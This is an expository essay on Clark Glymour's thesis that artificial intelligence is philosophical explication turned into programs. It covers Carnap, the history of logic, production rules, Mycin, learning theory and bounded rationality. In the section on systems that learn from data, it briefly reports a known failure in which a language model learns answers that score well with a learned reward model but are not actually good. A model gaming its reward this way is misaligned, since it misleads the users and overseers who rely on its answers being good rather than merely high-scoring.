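# Clark Glymour's thesis that artificial intelligence is philosophy

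## What Glymour claimed in 1988, and the background to it

In *Artificial intelligence is philosophy* (1988), an essay of 13 pages, the American philosopher of science Clark Glymour argued that work in artificial intelligence (AI) is philosophical work. The abstract opens with the thesis: "Artificial intelligence is philosophical explication turned into computer programs." Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that does the same work better. Glymour goes on to make four assertions:

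- AI arose historically when people took the explications that philosophers had provided and found computable extensions and applications of them.
- New programming tools have made it nearly automatic to turn certain sorts of philosophical explication into programs. His example is the production rule system, which runs on instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".
- By 1988 AI researchers no longer took most of their philosophical theories directly from the philosophical literature, but the theories are no less philosophical for that.
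- Computer science shows that there is more to philosophy than people might have thought, and it contains new philosophical contributions of its own.

The thesis is unqualified, but the assertions are more modest. A field's origins don't determine what it is now (chemistry owes a good deal to alchemy), and the point about programming tools covers only some explications. The thesis therefore depends mostly on the assertion that theories developed within AI are philosophical too. That assertion needs a standard for "philosophical" other than who wrote a theory and where it appeared. The obvious candidate, which comes from the thesis itself, is that a theory is philosophical if it explicates something.

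### What an explication is

Carnap set out the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), and one of his examples was the word "warm". People sort things into warm and cold by feel, which is unreliable. The same tap water feels warm to a hand that has just held snow and cold to one that has just left a hot bath. The comparison "warmer than" is an improvement because it puts things in order. Temperature goes further and gives each thing a number that anyone with a thermometer can check.

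Carnap set four requirements for a good explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of the old one's uses. It should be exact, with stated rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws, as temperature does in the law relating it to the pressure and volume of a gas. And it should be simple, though simplicity matters only when the other three requirements leave a choice.

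The new concept does not have to match the old one perfectly. On a winter morning a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it, although both are at the same temperature. Someone who has adopted the concept of temperature trusts the thermometer over their hand. Carnap thought it a mistake to ask whether an explication is true, because the old concept was too vague to fix a right answer. It makes more sense to ask how well the new concept works.

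A concept can be exact without providing a program. "The best move in this chess position" is exact, since the rules of chess determine which moves lead to a win, but the definition does not tell a computer how to find that move in the time available. Somebody has to supply a procedure, and often has to narrow or alter the concept so that a procedure can handle it. Glymour's phrase "computable extensions and applications" allows for this extra work.

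The example of temperature also exposes a difficulty for the thesis. If explicating a vague concept is enough to make a theory philosophical, then the physicists who gave us temperature were doing philosophy, and so is nearly everyone who introduces an exact measure of anything. Glymour could accept that, but the thesis would then be much less informative about AI in particular. To keep it interesting, he needs to limit it to concepts in which philosophers have a special stake, such as evidence, cause, proof, belief and reason.

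### Glymour, and the AI of his day

Glymour came to the subject from the philosophy of science. He told Jan Sprenger (2013) in an interview for *The Reasoner* that the teacher who inspired him at university in Montana was Cynthia Schuster, a student of Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach, like Carnap, was a leading logical empiricist, one of the philosophers who wanted their subject to meet the standards of logic and natural science. Schuster had studied alongside Wesley Salmon, who took Glymour on as a doctoral student at Indiana. Glymour's book *Theory and Evidence* (1980) addressed a traditional problem of that school, how evidence bears on a hypothesis. He told Sprenger that when he wrote it he thought everything had to be done in full generality in formal logic "or not at all".

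In 1984 Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh asked Glymour to set up a philosophy department. He hired the graduate students he was already working with on computer methods for finding causes in data. In 1987 they published a program, TETRAD, and a book about it subtitled "Artificial Intelligence, Philosophy of Science and Statistical Modeling". According to his Carnegie Mellon publication list, he also published comments that year titled "Android Epistemology", his name for the study of how possible machines could know, believe and reason. So by 1988 he had spent several years turning a philosophical problem into software. This experience is a reason to take his account of the process seriously, though it may not have been typical of AI.

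The essay appeared in James Fetzer's collection *Aspects of artificial intelligence* (1988), alongside work sympathetic to its thesis. Donald Nute's chapter on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn conclusions, was subtitled "a philosophical analysis in Prolog" (Prolog is a programming language).

In 1988, most AI programs manipulated symbols by rules that people had written by hand. *Philosophy of AI*, a survey chapter from 2025, calls the research programme behind them "classical AI" and describes it as an attempt to model intelligence as "rule-based computation over symbolic representation". In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how the most logic-minded researchers wanted such a system to work. The designers store facts about the world as sentences in a formal language and treat them as axioms, and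 an inference engine computes what follows from them. If a robot's sensors deliver the sentence that the edge of a cliff is near, the engine retrieves the stored sentences about cliffs, gravity, damage and brakes and derives the conclusion that the robot should halt, and the robot halts. Dennett noted that the hard part was doing all this before the robot went over the edge.

One large project of this kind was Douglas Lenat's CYC, whose staff were writing down millions of pieces of common sense by hand. Lenat expected the inference engine to deduce whatever else it needed from these, for instance that people generally prefer not to have their feet cut off. Dennett reported estimates that the project would take person-centuries of work, and said that AI's opinion setters had little enthusiasm for it. Elsewhere in Fetzer's volume, *Logic for the new AI* (1988) reports growing recognition that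 the field's traditional methods were inadequate for many tasks. Glymour was describing classical programs, in which one could open the file and find the theory written out line by line. Today's leading systems acquire most of their abilities by training on very large bodies of data.

### Claims that resemble it

Most philosophers who were interested in AI at the time were interested for another reason. They saw it as an attempt at an existence proof for the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a form of computation. A program with the same inputs and outputs as a person would be evidence that cognition is nothing more than computing. Kevin Kelly, one of the students Glymour had hired, described this reasoning in *Artificial intelligence and effective epistemology* (1988), his chapter in the Fetzer volume.

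Glymour's thesis does not depend on minds being computers. Even if they are not, a program that weighs symptoms to identify a disease would still embody an exact account of how evidence supports a diagnosis, and that would be enough for Glymour. A program that imitated a person perfectly, by a process nobody could interpret, would be awkward for him. It would please a believer in the computational theory of mind, but nobody could identify the explication in it.

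The philosophy of AI relates to AI roughly as the philosophy of physics relates to physics. Its practitioners examine the field's methods and ask whether a machine could really think. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, expected them to argue with Hubert Dreyfus, who held that AI is impossible, and with John Searle, who held that the concept is incoherent. He doubted that they would affect AI research any more than philosophers of science usually affect science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the philosophy of AI from "philosophical AI", its term for the AI research that some philosophers do as philosophy. Glymour belongs with philosophical AI, but his thesis covers far more people, including engineers with no philosophical intentions.

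The chapter after Glymour's in the Fetzer volume is Bruce Buchanan's *Artificial intelligence as an experimental science* (1988). Buchanan saw no compelling reason why observation and experiment, which had served the physical sciences so well, should not work for AI too. The two positions can be combined more easily than their titles suggest, because Carnap judged an explication partly by how fruitful it was, and running a program on many cases is one way to test that.

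Dennett came closest to Glymour's wording. He wrote in the same year that "AI is, in large measure, philosophy," because its researchers work on recognisably philosophical questions: what meaning is, what reasoning is, and how people make and justify decisions. He thought of most AI projects as thought experiments that have to run on a computer. A programmer therefore has to work out details that a philosopher imagining a reasoning mind can leave out. The finished program may then fail in a way the programmer never expected, whereas Dennett observed that philosophers are very rarely surprised by their own thought experiments.

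Dennett's claim that AI is "in large measure" philosophy is weaker than Glymour's claim that it is philosophy. The deeper difference is that Dennett located the philosophy in the questions and in the imaginative exercise, and was quite prepared for the answers to be ugly. He suspected that the mind is a gadget, a collection of partly integrated devices and makeshift fixes of the sort that natural selection produces, and that the way to study it is reverse engineering. Such a collection need not contain an exact concept of anything. Dennett did grant that the logic-minded researchers, with their axioms and inference engines, had philosophical ancestors. He called their central idea a gift from Boole, Frege, Russell and the other creators of modern logic. This is very close to Glymour's claim about AI's origins, except that Dennett applied it to only one faction in the field.

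McCarthy's position is weaker again, and in places it counts against Glymour. McCarthy, who helped found AI, had been saying since at least his 1987 notes, headed *AI and philosophy for Daedalus paper*, that serious AI research requires taking positions on issues that only philosophers had studied. In his 1996 paper he explained that a robot with human-level intelligence needs a general view of the world in which to organise facts, including some concept of what knowledge is and how one gets it. But this was a claim about what AI would need, and he found no philosophical position on knowledge, free will or ethics defined well enough to serve as the basis of a usable program. He did credit philosophers with help on narrower topics, such as speech acts (promising, asking and the like) and modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility).

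He also said that most AI work of the time required no philosophy. Mycin, a program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, had no way to represent a process taking place in time, and a chess program needed no philosophy. In such cases, he said, the designer "does the philosophy in advance", and the finished program contains only a narrow picture of its subject.

Glymour can use that last remark, since a designer who does some philosophy and then writes the result into the program is doing what his thesis describes. This description fits Mycin reasonably well, because its designers had to decide how strongly a given finding supports a given diagnosis. It is harder to apply to chess programs. One could say that the rule by which a chess program scores positions is an explication of "good position", but by that standard almost any program contains an explication of something,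 and the thesis is again no longer about AI in particular.

### A claim about AI and advice to philosophers

Glymour has also held that philosophers should produce methods, including algorithms, that people in other fields can use. This report calls that view the recommendation and the 1988 thesis the descriptive claim, because different texts support them. The 1988 abstract supports only the descriptive claim and contains no advice.

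The recommendation comes from statements he made more than twenty years later. In a 2011 manifesto, which other philosophers quoted and disputed in the blog discussion *Formal philosophy is not parochial* (2011), he complained that philosophers had given up trying to learn to write a decent algorithm. In 2013 he told Sprenger that students of the philosophy of science in most American and British departments "can't write an algorithm, can't code". In 2018 he told the interviewer Richard Marshall, in *Bayes arrows*, that most philosophers "are trained not to know statistics or computation".

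Neither view follows from the other. Someone who thinks AI is just engineering could still want philosophers to write algorithms, because good algorithms are useful. Someone who accepts that AI is philosophy could still conclude that philosophers should leave it to the computer scientists, who by Glymour's own account were already making new contributions. Glymour came close to the second position in the 2018 interview. He told Marshall that by the 1980s computer science and statistics were increasingly taking over the study of scientific method, and that after that, a young person with his interests would have had to be "very ambitious or foolhardy or not really smart" to choose philosophy over statistics and machine learning.

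## From philosophical definition to computer program

### Theories of proof

Glymour asserts in his 1988 abstract that AI arose from computable extensions of philosophers' explications, but he gives no history to support this. Glymour (1992) supplied one in *Thinking Things Through*, an introduction to philosophy for students. The book presents computer science as the result of more than 2,000 years of attempts to answer the question "What is a proof?"

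Aristotle's answer was the syllogism, a form of argument such as "all A are B; all B are C; so all A are C", which is valid whatever the letters stand for. His theory handles kinds of things and their properties, but not relations between things. Glymour shows that the theory cannot reproduce even the first proof in Euclid's geometry.

The next step came from Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Franciscan who hoped to convert Muslims by showing them how God's attributes combine. He built machines out of rotating discs with letters around the rims. Each letter stood for an attribute, such as goodness or greatness, and turning the discs paired the attributes. Glymour finds in this device the serious ideas that reasoning consists of taking symbols apart and recombining them, and that a machine can do it. Leibniz took up both ideas in the seventeenth century. He wanted a dictionary that would break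 every concept into its simplest parts. "Socrates is snub-nosed" would then be true if the list of parts for "Socrates" included the list for "snub-nosed", and a mechanical procedure could compare the lists. But Leibniz could not handle relations either.

In the mid-nineteenth century George Boole turned the idea of an algebra of thought into a working theory. If x stands for Manx cats and y for cats with tails, then "Manx cats are tailless" becomes x · y = 0, meaning that nothing belongs to both groups. Gottlob Frege then added relations and a notation that distinguishes "everyone loves someone" from "there is someone whom everyone loves". His rules of inference refer only to the shapes of formulas, so checking a proof is mechanical.

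Leibniz also wanted a procedure that would determine, for any premises and conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. In the 1930s, logicians including Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists for Frege's logic. To do so they needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, and the theory of computation grew out of their definitions. This is probably the best single example in support of Glymour's thesis, because the exact definition closely fitted the vague concept it replaced, and few explications have been as fruitful.

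This line of work reaches AI with the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived in December 1955 and developed with J. C. Shaw. According to the biographical memoir *Allen Newell*, the program is usually considered the birth of AI, though Popular Science reports that the label is still disputed. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had continued Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *The Logic Theorist and its children* adds that one of the program's proofs was more elegant than the original.

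The program used Russell and Whitehead's definition of proof, but their work did not provide a method for finding proofs. Their rules permit an enormous number of steps at any point, and most of these do not help complete the proof. So the programmers added heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but sometimes fail. To prove B, for example, the program could look for an established statement of the form "if A then B" and try to prove A instead. The abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND report on the design, compares the program's heuristics to methods that researchers had observed in people solving problems. The program therefore owed something to psychology as well as to philosophy. This contrasts with Glymour's account of modern logic, which he holds emerged only when people stopped treating logic as a description of how minds work.

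This history is good evidence that logic-based AI descends from philosophy, but it does not show that the field is still philosophy, just as chemistry's descent from alchemy does not make it alchemy. Frege developed his logic to show that arithmetic is nothing but logic. That project failed, but his logic turned out to be useful for purposes he had not planned. An engineer can use it to verify a circuit design without asking whether arithmetic is logic.

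A better argument for counting the Logic Theorist as philosophy starts from the program's purpose, which *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) describes as learning "how it is possible to solve difficult problems", such as proving theorems or discovering scientific laws. Glymour regards questions about how a computer could possibly do what people do as typically philosophical. But this argument depends on what the programmers were asking, and does not require that they knew of Frege.

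### Reading a sentence as a rule

The claim that certain explications turn into programs almost automatically rests on what Glymour called "the ambiguity between conditional sentences and procedural rules". Suppose a simple theory of promising consists of two conditionals:

1. If someone has promised to do something, they are obliged to do it.
2. If someone is obliged to do something, it is wrong for them not to do it.

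These sentences are claims that could be true or false, but a program can use them as production rules, which are instructions for changing its working memory, the store of facts it has so far. In the basic cycle that Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe, the program finds the rules whose conditions match the memory, selects from them, and carries out their actions. It stops when no rule applies.

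Start with one fact in memory, that Ana has promised to return a book.

- **Cycle 1:** Rule 1 matches. The program adds "Ana is obliged to return the book."
- **Cycle 2:** Rule 2 now matches. The program adds "It is wrong for Ana not to return the book."

Neither rule produces anything new, so the program halts. Nobody had to design an algorithm for reasoning about promises, because a general-purpose interpreter ran the theory more or less as it stood. This is the convenience that Glymour had in mind.

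Even this run relied on a convention that is not in the theory. In cycle 2 the promise was still in memory, so rule 1 matched again, and a naive program could have kept firing it forever. *Production System for Animal Identification*, a teaching example, handles this with explicit control rules, and its program skips a rule that has become redundant.

The two readings also lead to different conclusions. Suppose the memory contains only the fact that Ana is *not* obliged to return the book. The first reading implies that she did not promise to return it, by modus tollens (from "if A then B" and "not B", infer "not A"). The production rule produces no conclusion, because it applies only when the memory contains a promise. A programmer who wants the inference has to write another rule, although a logician would say that the new rule adds nothing to the theory.

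The sentences together also entail that breaking a promise is wrong, whether or not anybody has made one. If its memory is empty, the program halts immediately without deriving this. The rules capture one use of the theory, working forwards from known facts, which is enough for some purposes.

Exceptions cause more trouble. Suppose one rule concludes that a bird can fly, and another concludes that a bird cannot fly if it is a penguin. If Tweety is a penguin, both rules match. Read as universal sentences, "all birds fly" and "no penguins fly" contradict each other once there is a penguin, since penguins are birds. The program therefore needs a policy for choosing between the rules. It could take the one that comes first in the list, but then its conclusion would depend on the order in which someone entered them. It could also take the rule that matches the most recent fact, or the one with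 the more specific conditions. Choosing the more specific rule gives the right answer here, provided the program then blocks the other one.

Covrigaru and Kieras (1987) reported that programmers can find it difficult to predict or control when a given rule will fire, because many production systems have complex conventions for firing rules. This is awkward for Glymour's claim that production systems require "little explicit worry about control structure", the part of a program that determines which step comes next.

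The Tweety problem is philosophical as well as practical. Glymour discusses a version in which people hear that Tweety is a bird and conclude that it flies, then withdraw that conclusion when they hear that it is an ostrich. The principles behind such reasoning were still a major research topic in 1992. The control strategy "prefer the more specific rule" is a partial theory of when an exception defeats a generalisation. So some of the philosophy in a production system may lie in its control structure, which Glymour suggested programmers had little need to worry about.

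### What Mycin's rules left out

Mycin provides a much larger test. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan designed it around a simple, uniform set of rules that would be easy to change, and it did well in formal evaluations. This success suggested that its rules could also teach medical students, and the computer scientist William Clancey worked on Guidon, a tutoring program that would use them. In his report on the work, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), Clancey described his surprise at how little Mycin's explanations could help a student.

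One of Mycin's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug accumulates in developing bones and permanently discolours teeth. The program didn't include this reason. The omission does no harm in ordinary cases, because the advice is still right. But Clancey pointed out that experts can break a rule in difficult cases because they can reason about its justification. A doctor might accept stained teeth to save a child's life, but Mycin had no basis for weighing one against the other.

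The program also followed a diagnostic strategy that nobody had stated explicitly. One rule, for alcoholic patients with meningitis, had five conditions and listed being over 17 just before being an alcoholic. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but in Mycin it determined the order of the questions, so the program did not ask whether a young child was an alcoholic. Clancey described the rule that governed the whole consultation as "a procedure, not a logical conjunction."

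When he listed Mycin's goals in the order it achieved them, they formed a sensible plan. The program established whether there was an infection, then what sort it was, then whether it was bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. But it tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, with no medical reasoning behind that order. Someone reading the rules could not easily tell which orderings mattered.

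This weakens the idea that one can simply read a classical program's theory from its code. Glymour can reply that his abstract claims easy conversion only for "certain sorts" of explication. A theory converts easily if its conditionals work in any order, have no exceptions and can be applied without knowing the reasons for them. The theory of promising nearly meets these conditions, though a promise to commit a crime is an exception. But the qualification narrows his claim considerably, because the subject matter of Mycin, one of the best-known rule-based programs, did not meet them.

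Clancey's remedy helps Glymour's case more than his criticism hurts it. Clancey reorganised Mycin's rules into a new system, Neomycin, which stated the diagnostic strategy separately, in rules with no medical content. One of these rules was to pursue unusual causes of a disorder after considering the common ones. To repair the program, Clancey had to say explicitly what good diagnostic reasoning consists of. He called this an epistemological study, and it looks very much like explication. It supports the thesis that AI researchers do philosophical work, but counts against the claim that turning a theory into a program is nearly automatic.

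Glymour later stressed the difficulty himself. In *Thinking Things Through* he retells Dennett's story about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room. The battery is on a wagon with a bomb, so the robot pulls out both and blows up. Its designers build another to work out all the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still deducing that the stars will continue to shine. They give a third robot a theory of relevance, but it blows up too, because it spends its time identifying irrelevant consequences one by one.

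Philosophers have much to offer on relevance, since confirmation, explanation and causation can all be seen as kinds of relevance. But as Glymour says, defining relevance is quite different from showing how a computer could find the relevant facts. Finding a "computable extension" of a definition may therefore take most of the effort.

### Theories from outside philosophy

Glymour's abstract also asserts that theories which AI researchers devise for themselves are no less philosophical than those they borrow. In the last chapter of his 1992 book, Glymour asks what makes some technical work philosophy, when it could equally pass for statistics, physics or computer science. He gives four marks of philosophical work:

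- It tries to make sense of a whole enterprise that seems deeply puzzling, as Dennett and Jerry Fodor did with cognitive science.
- It deliberately violates a discipline's assumptions for a good reason. Teddy Seidenfeld, for instance, rejected some of the usual axioms of probability in order to represent the human situation better.
- It applies rational standards that a discipline has neglected. Peter Spirtes held methods of finding causes to standards of reliability that statisticians had applied to other problems.
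- It has characteristic motives, such as wanting to know who we are, what we can know and how best to live.

A person can meet any of these marks without being a professional philosopher. Glymour observes that more physicists than philosophers have worried about how to interpret quantum mechanics. The marks therefore support his view that a theory's source doesn't determine whether it is philosophical.

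These marks fit the rest of the 1988 thesis less well. None of them mentions explication, and they apply to only some AI work. Clancey was making sense of an enterprise when he asked what a rule contains. The creators of the Logic Theorist wanted to know how problem solving is possible, which Glymour counts as a philosophical motive. But a programmer who types in the tetracycline rule, or adjusts a chess program until it wins more games, need not be doing anything on the list. If the marks are read strictly, "AI is philosophy" is an informative claim, but it is false of the field as a whole.

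Read loosely, Glymour's marks of philosophy make his thesis true by definition. The mathematicians who developed non-Euclidean geometry violated the assumptions of their discipline for good reason, and an interest in what we can know could cover most of science. Glymour does not present the marks as a strict definition, so he is not committed to either a loose or a strict reading. But his thesis is only worth arguing about if some possible AI work would not count as philosophy.

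The marks also depend heavily on people's aims. Two programmers could write identical programs, one to understand reasoning and the other to sell software, and only the first might be doing philosophy. In 1988 Glymour had found the philosophy in the theories themselves. That test suits his purposes better, provided it covers only concepts in which philosophers have a special stake, because we can examine a program and ask which concept it makes exact.

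### Systems that learn from data

This test is hard to apply to a large language model. A training procedure uses vast amounts of text to set the very large number of numerical values in the model's network. The designers specify the network and the procedure, but they don't write a definition of evidence or cause. The finished model may use the word "cause" correctly in thousands of contexts, yet its file contains only numbers. Carnap wanted stated rules for using a concept, and nobody has stated any for the model, although its calculations are exact. So it seems wrong to describe the model as an explication turned into a program.

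Glymour does not discuss this case in his abstract, but the most natural reply on his behalf is that the explication lies in the goal of the training. In the first stage, a language model receives a penalty of −log *p* for each piece of text, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. A human forecaster facing the same penalty would do best, on average, by reporting their real degree of belief. The formula is therefore a respectable explication of accurate prediction, and it is closely related to the theory of rational belief, which Glymour traces to philosophers.

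The formula covers only prediction. Models first trained to predict can go on to write proofs and computer programs, but the formula includes no account of what makes a proof valid or a program good.

Later training often comes closer to explication. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The score is an exact number that replaces the vague concept of a good answer. In a familiar failure, the model learns to produce answers that score well but that people would not call good on reflection. The score then fails Carnap's requirement that the new concept be similar to the old one. But since the score comes from a trained network, developers can calculate it for any answer without being able to state the rule behind it.

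Some systems combine learning with a program of the classical kind. A trained model proposes a proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step against explicit rules of the sort that Frege introduced. The explication is in the checker, where it is easy to find. The ability to find the proof, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had tried to write down as heuristics, is in the trained model.

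Glymour could also appeal to the theory of learning. A theory that defines reliable learning from data and establishes which methods can achieve it is clearly an explication. Glymour included work by Kevin Kelly and others on the mathematics of reliable inference among his examples of contemporary philosophy. By that standard, a good deal of research about learning systems is philosophical. The point is harder to extend to the systems themselves. Engineers often discover by trial and error that a training method works before anyone can explain why, and in those cases nobody has turned a theory into a program.

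## What computation adds to the theory of knowledge

Glymour ended his 1988 abstract by asserting that computer science contains "new and interesting philosophical contributions", but he didn't name any. The best candidates come from android epistemology, his inquiry into what possible machines could know. *Android Epistemology* (Ford, Glymour and Hayes, 1995) collects essays on the subject, which the publisher's description extends to machines' attitudes, desires and actions. The updated 2006 version includes Margaret Boden on whether a robot could be creative and a group of chapters on the frame problem, the difficulty that destroyed Dennett's robots (contents posted to a mailing list by McCarty, 2022, in *android epistemology*).

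Glymour ends his chapter on the computational concept of mind in *Thinking Things Through* by asking how a computationally bounded agent could possibly do what humans do, and what norms of rationality apply to it. Such an agent is a reasoner that can do only what computation allows with limited time and memory.

In *Android Epistemology for Babies*, Glymour (2000) studied human abilities by asking how an infant android might learn causes. When his baby daughter cried at night, the lights came on before a parent arrived, but the lights did not bring the parent. An android that learned only which events go together would get this wrong. It could discover its mistake by switching on a light itself and noticing that nobody came. Once it had separated causes from mere associations, it would need to consider only a few possible causes to predict an action's effects, which might solve the frame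 problem. Glymour warned that the procedure could fail if the android missed a common cause. He also admitted that he had no idea how his daughter had built up coherent causal knowledge.

### Fifty sentences

The standard theory of rational belief holds that a person's beliefs should be consistent and their degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The question about norms arises because a bounded agent cannot fully meet these standards.

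Take two sentences, "it is raining" and "the road is wet". There are four combinations of true and false, which logicians call state descriptions. Suppose someone assigns these probabilities:

| | Road wet | Road dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0.3 | 0 |
| **No rain** | 0.1 | 0.6 |

These four numbers determine every other probability in this small language. For example, the probability that the road is wet is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

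Each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. With 50 sentences there are 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, and an arbitrary probability distribution needs a number for each one except the last, which is fixed because the numbers must add up to 1. Glymour concluded that nobody could keep so many numbers in their head. A modern data centre could store them in about nine million gigabytes, but it couldn't store the numbers for 300 sentences. Those have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, and Glymour thought a realistic language would need a few thousand sentences.

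Some distributions are much easier to store. If the 50 sentences are independent, 50 numbers are enough. A bounded agent can therefore have coherent degrees of belief only if they follow some pattern that lets the agent store them in less memory. Limited memory restricts which opinions the agent can hold, whatever the evidence.

More memory would not remove another limit. Glymour calls a probability measure nondogmatic if it gives zero only to contradictions. This is an attractive requirement, because a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever evidence comes in. But in a language rich enough to express relations such as "loves", no computable measure can give zero to all the contradictions and to nothing else. Glymour set the proof as an exercise for students, and it is short:

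1. An argument is valid exactly when its premises contradict the denial of its conclusion.
2. Suppose a program could calculate a measure that gave zero to exactly the contradictions.
3. To test any argument, one could join its premises to the denial of its conclusion and ask the program for the probability. Zero would mean that the argument was valid.
4. The program would then decide validity for every argument, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

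Having the program only approximate the probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. For any sentence, one could compute its probability ever more accurately while searching for a proof that it is a contradiction. Either the probability would turn out to be above zero or the search would find a proof, so this procedure would still decide validity, which no program can do. Any computable measure must therefore either permanently rule out some real possibility by giving it probability zero or give some contradiction a probability above zero.

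This is a good example of what Glymour promised in his abstract. It took the theory of computation to determine whether any procedure could be both open-minded and coherent, a requirement that looks harmless until someone raises that question.

### Norms that nobody can meet

If people are computationally bounded, they can no more satisfy the standard theory of rationality than they can jump over the moon, in Glymour's comparison. He asks what the point is of a theory that requires people to do things they cannot do.

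Glymour considers the reply that the theory defines what a mistake is, and that people can and should correct the mistakes they notice, even though nobody can find them all. He objects that correcting a mistake won't make a bounded agent perfectly rational. It might bring the agent closer, but in 1992 there was no developed theory of what "closer" meant. Statisticians and philosophers have since proposed measures of incoherence, which partly answer this objection.

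His other objection is that correcting one mistake may cause another. Suppose Ben gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so he lowers the probability of rain to 0.5. But he has also given 0.55 to "rain and strong wind", which was acceptable before and is now higher than the probability of rain alone. He can lower that too, but then he has to check whatever depended on it, and at some point he has to stop. Glymour's own example was his word processor, which he had never fully mastered. He put up with the formatting errors because he thought the time needed to become an expert would cause him to make worse mistakes elsewhere.

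These objections work well against a general duty to correct mistakes, but there are still many reasons to correct particular ones. A nurse who notices that a patient's chart gives two different doses of the same drug should find out which is right because the wrong dose could harm the patient, not because the nurse's beliefs fall short of an ideal. This suggests judging bounded agents by whether their methods achieve their goals.

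### Finding the truth without knowing it

Kelly used the phrase "effective epistemology" in the title of his 1988 chapter. In logic, "effective" describes what a step-by-step procedure can do, so an effective epistemology is a theory of knowledge for reasoners who have to follow procedures. Glymour recalls on his Carnegie Mellon web page that he and Kelly extended Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold's learning theory to the learning of formalised theories, and that Kelly then took this work much further. Researchers in the programme that grew out of it judge methods by how well they find the truth. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* asks "why bother with" coherence and rational degrees of belief if they don't help.

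The central idea is learning in the limit. A method learns in the limit if, in every situation under consideration, it eventually settles on the right answer and never changes it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. After the first black raven she conjectures that all ravens are black, and she keeps that conjecture until she sees one that isn't. If every raven she will ever see is black, she is right from the start, though she can never be certain that the next one will be black. If not, she will eventually see a counterexample, and from then on she is right and knows it.

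A sceptic who refuses to go beyond the evidence does worse by this standard, because if all ravens are black, the sceptic never answers the question. The argument assumes that the inquiry would eventually come across a non-black raven if there are any, an assumption Lin (2024) states explicitly in *Convergence to the Truth*. It does not assume that nature is uniform.

Carnap objected to this way of justifying induction in 1945, when he was discussing Reichenbach, because a guarantee about the long run does not determine what anyone should believe now. An ornithologist could declare after ten black ravens that not all ravens are black, change her mind later, and still reach the truth in the end. Lin replies by adding a requirement of stability, which means never giving up the truth once one has it. Suppose that black ravens keep coming and she switches to "all ravens are black" at the hundredth.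 She has to switch at some point, or she would never be right in a world where all ravens are black. But if the two-hundredth raven is white, she was right at the tenth and abandoned the truth at the hundredth. So requiring stability as well as eventual truth rules out her declaration at the tenth raven.

This answers Carnap, but only partly. An ornithologist who suspends judgement for the first million black ravens and then generalises also meets both requirements, because they don't determine how soon she should reach a conclusion.

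Kelly's programme also connects induction with a problem in computer science. Suppose someone asks whether a running program will run forever. If it stops, the answer is no, but however long it has run, it might still stop later. One can conjecture that it will run forever and withdraw the conjecture if it stops, which is the same method the ornithologist uses. According to Carnegie Mellon University, philosophers from Hume onwards were therefore wrong to begin by separating questions of logic and mathematics from questions about the world. They should first have asked how far any method can solve a given question. The analogy is illuminating, but the traditional distinction still has some use. One can prove that some programs never stop, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself, but there is no comparable proof about ravens.

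Computability makes little difference to the raven problem, because the method is so simple. It matters much more in a problem from *Thinking Things Through*. A large number of sealed boxes run the same program, which gives an output for every input. Researchers can try any input, and after each observation they guess the program. With unlimited powers, they could list all the programs that always give an output and guess the first one that fits the observations so far. They would eventually eliminate every wrong program listed before the first right one. But no computer can compile that list, and Glymour cites a theorem that no other computable method succeeds for every such program either.

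This is awkward for psychologists who think the mind is a computer, because on their view they are computers too. They have no general method for discovering the mind's program from its inputs and outputs. Glymour argued that they need prior knowledge to narrow the possibilities, or other evidence, such as response times, people's reports of their own reasoning, and how the brain works.

### Proof and experiment

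Glymour called the question of how a bounded agent could do what humans do "an a priori question, not an empirical one", and compared it to the questions Kant asked. Psychologists study how people learn a language or predict the effects of an action, whereas Glymour wanted to know how computation could be organised so that something could do these things at least as well. Some answers can be proved without experiments, such as the result that no computable measure assigns zero to all contradictions and to nothing else.

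McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued for studying what an observer can conclude from the available information separately from how a program should search for that conclusion. A single account of what can be concluded could then serve many different search programs.

Buchanan thought that the experimental methods of the physical sciences would also suit AI. He presented his chapter mostly as a description of how researchers already worked, and partly as advice on how they could be more productive.

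Experiments can answer questions that proofs leave open, as one of Glymour's puzzles illustrates. A company makes bank vaults with combination locks. For each lock, it randomly chooses a set of combinations that will open it, with every possible set equally likely. In the worst case only one combination works, and a thief may have to try them all. The company truthfully advertises that the number of attempts needed in this worst case grows exponentially with the number of dials. But on average half the combinations work, so a thief needs only about two attempts. Both calculations are mathematical, but the average depends on how the company chooses the combinations, which a thief facing an unfamiliar brand of vault would have to find out by trying some. Similarly, a theorem may establish that a program will be very slow in the worst case, but people usually have to run the program to find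 out how often such cases occur in a hospital or a warehouse.

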